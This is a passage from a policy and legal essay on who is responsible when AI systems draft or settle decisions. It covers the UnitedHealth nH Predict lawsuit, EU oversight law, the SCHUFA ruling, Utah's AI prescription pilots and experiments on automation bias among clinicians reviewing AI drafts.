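A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns the instructions staff received with an algorithm's output. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and a second family allege that the algorithm, nH Predict, determined when the payments ended. It predicts how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

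HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that internal documents set a target for staff at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the algorithm. In 2023, they had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's predictions or risk discipline. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to averages, an employee could keep one patient longer than predicted, but only by sending another home early. Either way, an employee who sided with a patient's doctor risked being disciplined for it.

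This is the best evidence for the organisational view in the three cases. The employee may have had the patient's file, the training to understand it and the formal power to disagree, but using them counted against her under the target.

The complaint also alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. This figure covers only appealed denials, so it isn't the algorithm's error rate, though it is often cited as one. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appealed, so 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, and patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. Still, an insurer that loses 90% of appeals has good reason to check the denials that patients didn't appeal.

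In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the families pursue their claim that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose how it built nH Predict, whether it intended the algorithm to replace doctors, and what savings it expected. By late September the court had not decided whether the families could represent other patients. UnitedHealth is contesting the case. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Cigna is being sued over doctors who allegedly denied claims in batches, at about one a second.

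In all three cases, the people affected had to work out who did what:

| | Humanities grants | *Mobley* | *Lokken* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drafter** | ChatGPT wrote the reasons on the list, and DOGE staff wrote the letters | Workday's software allegedly scored or rejected applicants | nH Predict allegedly supplied the length of stay |
| **Signatory** | McDonald, whose signature DOGE staff typed | A recruiter at each employer, usually unnamed | Whoever issued the denial for the insurer |
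| **Organisations** | NEH and DOGE | The employers and Workday | UnitedHealth and naviHealth |
| **Who answers** | The government, because DOGE decided without authority | Undecided; Workday may, as the employers' agent | Undecided; UnitedHealth may, for breach of contract |

The decisions in *Mobley* and *Lokken* may not be AI-drafted in the strict sense, because a score or a number of days is not a text with reasons. Either can still settle the outcome as firmly as a drafted text.

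### Rules that require a human overseer

Many laws respond to such cases by requiring a person to oversee the system. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that these rules can make things worse because people often can't do the oversight the rules expect, yet an agency can point to the overseer as proof that a flawed system is safe. The overseer then shields the agency and its supplier from criticism but doesn't protect people from the system's errors.

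Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned oversight would work. The public would then have a chance to review the proposal. In Nevada, the department would have to test whether referees with five minutes per case notice when the AI system has misunderstood a hearing. If they don't, the department couldn't use the system merely because a referee signs each ruling.

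The European Union's AI Act puts the duty of oversight on organisations, but it doesn't go as far as Green would. For systems the law classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system works, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

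The requirement of authority has practical value, because an employer that disciplined recruiters for departing from a score would find it hard to argue that they had the authority to override it. But neither article requires the organisation to prove that its overseers catch errors. An employer could train its recruiters, tell them about over-reliance and assign them the task, and they might still approve nearly everything.

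These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the European Parliament voted in June 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The change took effect in July.

### Paying without changing

An organisation can also treat penalties as a cost of doing business. Suppose an insurer saves *S* each time it wrongly refuses care, patients appeal a share *a* of those refusals, and every appeal succeeds. If the insurer only has to pay for the care it refused, it keeps an average of (1 − *a*)*S* per wrongful refusal. Removing that gain would take a further penalty of *S*(1 − *a*)/*a* for each successful appeal.

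At the 0.2% appeal rate alleged in *Lokken*, the insurer keeps 99.8% of the savings, so the penalty would have to be 499 times *S*. If *S* is $10,000, that is nearly $5 million per appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023. At that rate the penalty would be about $73,000, still more than seven times the cost of the care.

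This is why the disputes over class actions matter so much. A successful class action compensates people who never appealed, so it has much the same effect as raising *a* towards 100%. The insurer then loses most of its gain even without an extra penalty.

Even a large payment may not affect the people who designed the process. Shareholders or customers bear the cost, or taxpayers if the government loses, and the manager who set the target may have left the job. Fox and Cavanaugh were defendants in the grants case, but only in their official capacities, so the ruling bound the government and didn't make either of them pay anything.

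Thompson thought that when people share blame, it too easily falls on nobody. He argued that an official remains personally responsible for what she helped to cause, if she knew what she was doing and could have done otherwise. He therefore didn't conclude from the problem of many hands that only the organisation is responsible.

The case for organisational liability is that an organisation can alter thousands of decisions with one change. If UnitedHealth faced a large enough loss, it could quickly drop a target like naviHealth's, which would affect more decisions than any number of conscientious employees could. It is not yet known whether such losses change how organisations use AI, because *Mobley* and *Lokken* haven't reached a verdict and the grants ruling dealt with a single mass cancellation.

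### Someone to ask

The affected person may also care more about knowing whether a human reviewed their case than about getting money from an organisation. Mobley began to suspect that software was rejecting him when an email arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, and he wondered who could be looking at his application at that hour. Damages from Workday years later wouldn't tell him whether anyone had looked at it.

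A name on the letter doesn't solve this by itself. The humanities grantees received a name and an email address for urgent questions, but the man named had told DOGE that the decision was DOGE's to make. A named person is useful to a rejected applicant or patient only if that person knows why the decision was made and has the power to change it.

### Dividing the duties

The organisation and the signatory can both be responsible, and the share of one needn't reduce the share of the other. If a haulage company sends out a lorry with bad brakes and the driver is drunk, the company can't defend itself by pointing to the driver, or the driver by pointing to the brakes. A sensible division makes each party answer for what it controlled and could have known:

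| | The organisation answers for | The signatory answers for |
|---|---|---|
| **The system** | Showing that it suits the decision, and testing it | Reporting errors she notices |
| **Time** | Allowing enough to read each file | Using that time, and not signing a file as checked when she hasn't read it |
| **Evidence** | Giving her the original documents | Reading those on which the outcome depends |
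| **Disagreement** | Letting her override the system without penalty | Overriding it when she thinks it is wrong |
| **Repeated errors** | Tracking reversals and reopening similar cases | Correcting her own cases |
| **The person affected** | Paying compensation, and naming someone who can change the decision | Explaining her reasons |

A vendor such as Workday would answer for faults in its software that its customers had no way to discover. An employer couldn't easily learn from its own applicants that a feature marks down people with gaps in their work history, but a vendor with thousands of customers could test for it.

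The insurer's reviewer gets 40 files a day and has time to read 16. On this view, the insurer would answer for the other 24. She would answer for those 24 too if she signed them as checked, but not if she told her manager that she couldn't read them. If the insurer cut her load to 16 and she still didn't read them, the failure would be mostly hers.

A patient can't know whether the reviewer who signed a decision had the time, evidence and freedom to disagree with the system. The law could therefore presume that the organisation is responsible unless it proves that the reviewer had all three. The organisation is in the best position to prove this because it sets the quotas and keeps the records. But it could learn to produce the right paperwork, such as a training certificate and a policy that allows overrides, and shift the blame back to the reviewer. A court would have to look at how often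 reviewers overrode the system and what happened to them afterwards.

The division is also demanding for a signatory whose job is at risk. On 31 March 2025, the day before the first termination letters, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was under pressure from the top and would prefer him to stay on its side, but that he should tell them if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no such pressure from the White House. Under this division, DOGE would answer for choosing the grants and for the false claim of pressure. McDonald would still answer for letting it put his name on letters announcing decisions he knew he hadn't made.

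## The view that an AI that decides should be named as the decision-maker

On a fourth view, when a person signs an AI system's decision without weighing the case, the record should name the AI system as the decision-maker, and the people who used to sign should hear appeals instead. A record that names the signer misleads in much the same way as the letters that ended the humanities grants, which named the wrong decision-maker.

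### What a signature adds

Take Nevada's plan to have an AI system draft rulings on unemployment benefits and a referee spend five minutes on each. Suppose the system gets a share *e* of rulings wrong. The referee catches a share *c* of those errors, but she also changes a share *f* of the correct rulings for the worse. Her review improves the rulings overall only if *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*. If she catches 30% of errors and spoils 0.5% of correct rulings (both made-up figures), the results for 10,000 rulings are:

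| AI error rate (*e*) | Errors she corrects | Correct rulings she spoils | Effect of her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 48 | 102 fewer errors |
| 2% | 60 | 49 | 11 fewer errors |
| 1% | 30 | 50 | 20 more errors |

Reviewing 10,000 rulings for five minutes each takes 833 hours. If a full reconsideration takes three hours, as a ruling used to, the same time would allow 277 of them. With an error rate of 2%, the full reconsiderations would do more good than the quick reviews if they corrected more than 11 wrong rulings.

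An honest letter might tell a claimant that an AI system refused her claim, that no person considered it, that the employment department is responsible for the refusal, and that a referee will decide the case afresh if she asks. If the letter carried only a referee's name, she might assume that a person had already considered her claim, and not appeal. Pasquale already accepts a similar arrangement for fishing licences, and people who hold the fourth view would extend it to any decision where the signature has become a formality.

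### A name without legal personhood

Naming an AI system as the decision-maker doesn't make it a legal person, meaning something that, like a company, can own property and be sued. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites a 2017 European Parliament resolution that suggested considering the status of "electronic persons" for robots. A system with that status but no money couldn't compensate anyone. An AI system can be named as the decision-maker without such status, just as an accident report can name a failed brake as the cause of a crash.

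The label therefore doesn't establish who pays, who apologises and who corrects the mistake. In the grants case, a letter naming only ChatGPT would also have helped the government shift the blame. So a decision letter also has to name the organisation responsible for the decision.

After much back-and-forth over a draft, nobody may be able to tell whether the person or the AI system decided. Mukherjee and Chang call this "unmappability", the practical impossibility of reliably tracing parts of a result to the person or the machine. Where reasonable record-keeping can't show who contributed what, they want the law to treat the human and AI contributions as equivalent when allocating rights and responsibility.

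Wrongly naming an AI as the decision-maker would also be unfair to the person who decided. According to Mayer Brown, Michel Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review that a legal AI tool had only added authorities to the award that the Québec court annulled. If that is true, a record naming the tool as the decision-maker would have been false. The label is safest where an organisation has designed a process in which no person weighs the case.

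### When a score is the decision

European data protection law can already look beyond the person or company that formally makes the final decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, lawyers long worried that a narrow reading of "solely" might let an organisation escape the rule by adding a person at the last step.

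The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but wouldn't disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

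In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the judges worked through three conditions, all of which have to hold before Article 22 applies:

1. There must be a decision. The court gave the word a broad meaning, wide enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score met this condition too.

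The CJEU treated the score itself as a decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court therefore did not have to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had thought.

The judges also said that if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, the woman couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't count as having decided anything. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the score works, so she might not get an explanation from either company.

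Under the ruling, Article 22 prohibits such a score unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. The safeguards include at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own view and to challenge the result. This is fairly close to the fourth view, since the machine decides first and a person steps in on request.

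But the ruling places the duties on SCHUFA, the company, and none on its software. It also depends on a factual finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Applying it to an insurer's reviewer would require showing that she draws on the AI system's drafts as strongly as banks draw on SCHUFA's scores.

A reviewer's approval rate alone wouldn't show whether she is deciding anything, and it becomes less informative as the system improves. If the system is right in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of the drafts and one who reads nothing approves 100%. If the system is right in 99.5%, the difference shrinks to half a percentage point.

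### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing how far an AI system can make medical decisions by itself. Its Office of AI Policy can suspend state rules for a limited trial if the agency that enforces them agrees. In October 2025 the office signed a contract with Doctronic, a health technology company, which it later published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract lets Doctronic's AI system authorise the renewal of an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

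The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) set out the trial's three phases in a letter to the state's medical licensing board. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the system sends each renewal directly to the pharmacy, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. Converted into numbers per 1,000 requests, they look like this:

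| What happened | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| The AI system recommended renewal | 720 |
| – the first physician agreed (91%) | 655 |
| – only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| – neither agreed | 22 |
| The AI system passed the request to a physician | 280 |
| – physicians thought this was right (69%) | 193 |
| – physicians thought it overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

Adding the second physician's approvals raises agreement from 91% to 97%. But the second physician looked only at cases where the first had asked for more information, so this step could not lower the figure. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Utah has since started an independent review.

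Physicians don't always agree with each other either. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, claims that reviewers agreed with the AI system as often as they agreed among themselves. But Utah requires more agreement in a second renewal pilot, run by a company called Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians in that pilot must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 97% would fall short of both thresholds, although the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

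The licensing board learned of the Doctronic trial only after the system was live, and in April 2026 it called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. Utah kept the trial but dropped two drugs and set up a joint working group with the board. It also made the second phase harder to reach by requiring 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total.

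Seven months in, the trial was still in its first phase, in which the AI system recommended renewals and physicians approved them. The published figures therefore don't show how renewals turn out when nobody checks them first. The contract's 12 months ended in October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the programme, but didn't mention an extension.

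By then Utah had gone further with another company. Since 5 October, an app from Nolla Health has scanned patients' faces, scored their acne and chosen among eight creams and gels, so it issues new prescriptions rather than renewals. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. The app sends the next 400 patients' prescriptions by itself, with weekly reviews afterwards. After that stage, a physician checks at least 10% each month.

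### The name on the prescription

Utah lets an AI system decide on prescriptions but still puts a doctor's name on them. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the pilots is issued under the licence of a physician, the "prescriber of record", even in later phases, when that physician may never see it. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it.

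Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI and tell pharmacists which renewals are AI-generated (Drug Topics, 2026). Patients and pharmacists therefore know about the AI system's role, even though the official record names somebody else.

The state keeps a clinician's name on every order so that an accountable practitioner is behind it. But its contract with Doctronic removes part of that accountability. The licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI system, has no direct contact with the patient or another provider, and takes part only as the named prescriber. This is fair to the clinician, who had no chance to catch the AI's mistakes, but it also makes her less accountable than her name on the order suggests.

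The contract preserves patients' legal remedies, including the right to sue, and requires the company to insure itself against malpractice claims or pay them from its own funds. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complains that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. This complaint is stronger for lawsuits than for professional discipline, from which the contract protects the named clinician. Utah's slides list updated terms "to clarify liability", so the original terms evidently left some doubt.

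On the fourth view, the prescription would state that Doctronic's system authorised the renewal, that Doctronic is responsible for it, and that a named physician can answer questions. A pharmacist who doubted the dose would then know that the physician might not have seen the case before.

### Judging a machine by its results

Some defenders of machine decisions argue that the quality of a decision matters more than who or what made it. If an AI system rules as well as a judge, they say, the losing party has no more reason to complain than if a judge had ruled. Mukherjee and Chang list Eugene Volokh's article *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) among works on robot judges and courts that combine people and AI.

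They also cite a more cautious article by Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, which distinguishes "codified justice", the predictable application of rules, from "equitable justice", which leaves room for discretion. Re and Solow-Niederman argue that AI judging favours the first at the expense of the second, and worry that people won't be able to understand its decisions. An organisation that measured only consistency could miss both problems, because a system that never makes exceptions would score very well.

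Judging a decision by its results works best when someone can later find out whether it was right. Doctors can often tell whether a renewed prescription has caused harm. But in the warehouse worker's case, no later event will reveal whether her manager's remark about younger legs showed bias. We could compare an AI's ruling with those of several judges, but that would measure agreement with them, and they may all have made the same mistake.

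Even for prescriptions, the evidence is thin. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, called its system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Supporting that claim would require comparing patients whose renewals came from the AI system with similar patients whose renewals came from doctors. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so the safety record partly reflects their review.

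### Nobody to question or punish

A court can put a doctor under oath, and a licensing board can end her career, but neither can do the same to software. Public Citizen points out that in medicine, no software holds a licence or takes on a professional's ethical duties. An AI system can produce an apology or an explanation on request, but it has nothing to lose if the explanation is false.

People who hold the fourth view reply that the people who chose and instructed the system can still testify, as they did in the grants case. And the person whose name is on a decision often can't be questioned anyway, as with arbitrators under the American Arbitration Association's AI-led rules.

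As for punishment, the law can place liability on the operator, the organisation that runs the system. Where finding the cause of an error is intractable, Mukherjee and Chang propose relying instead on enterprise liability, or on strict or no-fault schemes for particular sectors. Under such schemes, a patient harmed by a bad renewal wouldn't have to prove that a programmer or a physician had been careless. Utah can also end a company's agreement at any time. In pilots like Nolla's, a critical failure immediately stops the system from prescribing by itself and returns every case to a physician. But a patient wouldn't learn from compensation or a suspension why she received the wrong drug, so the operator would also need a duty to investigate and tell her.

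Some laws rule out a machine decision-maker. Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure allows only human beings to serve as arbitrators. Mayer Brown explains that a French court could annul an award if AI had decided the case and the arbitrator merely signed. In the American Arbitration Association's process, a human signs the award, but under this reading her signature wouldn't prevent annulment if she hadn't decided the case.

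An honest label would therefore give the losing party in France grounds to seek annulment of the award, so an arbitrator who had left the case to an AI system would have a strong incentive to hide it. Supporters of labelling answer that the rule is a reason for her to decide the case herself, and doesn't justify naming the wrong decision-maker. A legislature that trusts AI to decide cases can change the rule, much as Utah set aside its requirement for a licensed prescriber. Until France does so, arbitrators there who leave cases to AI will have nothing to gain from disclosing it.

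### People who never appeal

The fourth view relies heavily on appeals, and most people don't appeal. They may be ill or unable to afford help, or they may believe the decision letter. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2,000 wrong. At the 0.2% appeal rate alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, a human would review four of the errors.

A random sample doesn't depend on anyone complaining. If reviewers check 10% of the 100,000 decisions, they will see about 200 of the errors, although they may not recognise them all. The sample has to include approvals as well as refusals, because few patients will appeal against receiving a drug they asked for, even if it is dangerous.

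Sampling works especially well for errors that repeat. If reviewers check a share *s* of decisions at random and the same error affects *k* people, the chance that at least one of those cases lands in the sample is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For a 10% sample:

| People affected by the same error | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
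| 44 | 99% |

Reviewers who check only a sample of cases will probably miss a single unusual mistake, and the person it harms will have to notice it herself. If a mistake is repeated, the organisation must also reopen the cases outside the sample.

The result also depends on who checks the decisions. Doctronic's own physicians judged its early renewals, and the company benefits from high agreement because that brings it closer to working without them. Nolla met the licensing board before Utah approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

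## Whether reviewers catch errors and keep their own judgement

The four views differ partly over facts. Three questions matter most: whether a person who reviews one AI draft catches its errors and keeps her own judgement, whether she still does so when there are many drafts, and whether it helps to disclose the AI system's part in a decision and save its drafts. If careful review works, people can reasonably treat the signatory as the author. If it works only for a few drafts a day, the organisation that sets the quota is more responsible. If it fails even on a single draft, there is a stronger case for naming the AI system as the decision-maker and spending the reviewer's time on appeals.

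Experiments can help show whether a reviewer catches the errors in a single draft, because researchers can plant the errors themselves and count how many she leaves in. Nobody in a working court has a list of a draft's errors to compare against. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where doctors already edit and sign AI-written text.

### Doctors editing patient messages

In some health systems, an AI system drafts replies to patients' online messages for their doctor to edit and send. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

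Twenty doctors reviewed four faulty drafts and, on average, missed two thirds of them. Each draft was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor addressed the faults in all four. Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

Doctors missed the errors more often than they left drafts untouched, so in at least a fifth of cases a doctor edited a faulty draft and left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the whole draft. The judge who changed two paragraphs of the warehouse worker's order may have checked the other ten pages closely or not at all.

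The doctors' confidence did not show how well they had done. Of the 20 doctors, 18 called the drafts trustworthy and 15 called them safe to use.

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so we can't tell whether the drafts led to more errors than doctors make unaided. Doctors may also behave differently in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. Doctors who ignore a poor draft avoid its errors, but the high rate of editing is less reassuring, because many of the edits in the simulation didn't fix the drafts' errors.

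The task is much like signing a decision, because in both a busy professional reads a fluent text, compares it with a file and signs it. The stakes are less similar, since a judge who expects an appeal may read more carefully than a doctor with a simulated inbox, though a real inbox also contains questions that someone's health depends on.

### Faulty advice to trained doctors

The doctors in the simulation may have known too little about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three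 of the six recommendations.

Doctors who received sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those who received some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group received faulty recommendations in three of six cases. If these didn't affect their scores in the other three, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

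Every doctor in the trial had AI advice, so the result shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did compare AI advice with none. Correct advice greatly improved diagnoses, while wrong advice made them less accurate than diagnoses made without help.

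This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation. The clearest estimate of its size comes from an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product would suggest a category for each image on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. No such product existed. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves and made the first ten correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

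| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did best, but even they erred more than half the time. An experienced judge would probably also do better than a new one, but wrong suggestions could still mislead her. The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble working in an office where the AI system has a good record. A reviewer there learns, with good reason, to trust the system, and then receives a draft that is wrong.

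These percentages don't transfer to real care, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong and nobody's treatment depended on the ratings. The effect looks smaller in real care, but it still occurs. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart drugs or blood thinners.

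People also defer to other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label. A clerk's mistaken memo can therefore mislead a judge much as an AI draft can. Other studies have produced conflicting results on the effect of labels. In some, people rely more on advice they think comes from a machine, and in others they punish a machine more heavily than a human expert for the same rate of errors.

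A specific warning seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 AI-trained doctors. Each doctor saw six recommendations, three of them faulty. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each case, calculated from the opinions of three AI models from different families. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit may be small.

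These lights reminded doctors to be careful and also showed them which cases deserved a second look. The American Arbitration Association could give its arbitrators a similar warning by having unrelated models check a draft award. The check would miss any mistake in the draft that the other models also made.

### Radiologists signing draft reports

Radiology reports resemble rulings more closely than a recommendation of one diagnosis does, because the radiologist receives a complete draft, edits it and signs it, and other doctors then act on it.

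*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested simulated AI drafts of radiology reports with one qualified radiologist and two trainees, using 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a standard template describing a healthy chest for half of the scans and from a simulated AI draft for the other half. The researchers had GPT-4 adapt the original reports into drafts, and planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

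The drafts cut the median time per report from 573 to 435 seconds. Signed reports contained an average of 0.27 significant errors with a draft and 0.38 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At first glance, the readers handled the planted errors well.

But these averages come from about eight errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 errors in 29 without. By a rough calculation that treats each error as independent, counts this small are compatible with anything from a 70% fall in errors to a 75% rise. The screen also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not, which made invented findings easy to spot. A tumour that the draft omitted would have had no highlight. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company that one of them co-founded. The study supports running a larger trial, as Acosta and colleagues propose, but it is not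 yet enough evidence to rely on review.

Larger studies with real patients are also fairly encouraging. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's images separately, one with an AI draft to edit and one without. Reports that began as AI drafts averaged 4.36 for quality, against 4.12 for the others. A senior radiologist, who could still catch what a junior had missed, then revised and finalised the reports. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* found that drafts in everyday clinical use were associated with faster reporting and no loss of quality, but its researchers didn't assign the drafts at random.

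The average quality score can rise even if reviewers miss a few dangerous errors, because most drafts are good and help the person editing them. That may be acceptable to a hospital, but the higher average doesn't help a patient whose tumour was missed or a claimant whose ruling contains an invented fact.

Reviewers may also grow more accepting with practice. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes a study, led by Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham in Boston, of AI-written chest X-ray reports. As the experiment went on, the radiologists' reading times fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of AI reports they found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

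The radiologists may have learned which drafts they could trust, or may have checked them less carefully. The researchers noted that approving more drafts without changes "did not necessarily impact" the accuracy of the final reports. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to plant errors early and late in the experiment and see whether the radiologists caught fewer of the late ones.

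### Looking for errors on purpose

People catch errors much better when that is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones found 80.0%. GPT-4 found 82.7% and took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds.

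The primary-care doctors, by comparison, caught a third of the faulty drafts. The two results aren't directly comparable because the errors differed. A careful reader can spot some confusions of left and right from the report alone, but a doctor may have to open the patient's record to find an error in a reply. The instructions also differed. The radiologists knew their task was to find mistakes, while the doctors had messages to answer and a plausible draft in front of them.

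The results for speech recognition are even more favourable. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person checking a transcript can compare it with what was said, and doesn't have to work out what the note should conclude.

Omissions are harder to catch than errors on the page because, according to the same review, the reader has to recognise for herself what is missing, such as an email that a draft award never mentions.

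So an institution that wants errors found should probably give one person the job of attacking the draft. Wingate's promise that a second clerk will read every draft independently comes close to this. How much the clerk catches will depend on whether he reads the file or only the draft.

### Judges and law students

The nearest legal experiment concerns default judgments in debt cases, where a court rules for the creditor because the debtor never responded. Nobody argues the debtor's side, so the court's own check is the debtor's only protection. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) audited 188 such cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had already ruled for the creditor. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the creditor should have received less. The audit also found that 32% contained errors that somebody should have corrected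 before the court ruled.

The researchers worked with court attorneys and judges to build an AI assistant that compares a case with a fixed list of legal requirements. For each requirement, it makes a recommendation and cites supporting documents. They then had 66 law students review cases with or without the assistant. Students who used it were 25.9% faster on the average requirement. On requirements that needed a long search through documents, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

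This is good evidence that AI can help a person review a legal file, and the audit shows how much the existing process had missed. But the assistant helped people check a creditor's paperwork and didn't draft reasons for a contested ruling. Its questions were also narrow, and a reader could confirm the answers on a cited page. No cited page can settle whether the manager's remark about younger legs shows bias. The students had more time and resources than court staff, so a court clerk might rely on the recommendations more than the students did, or might benefit more from the saved time.

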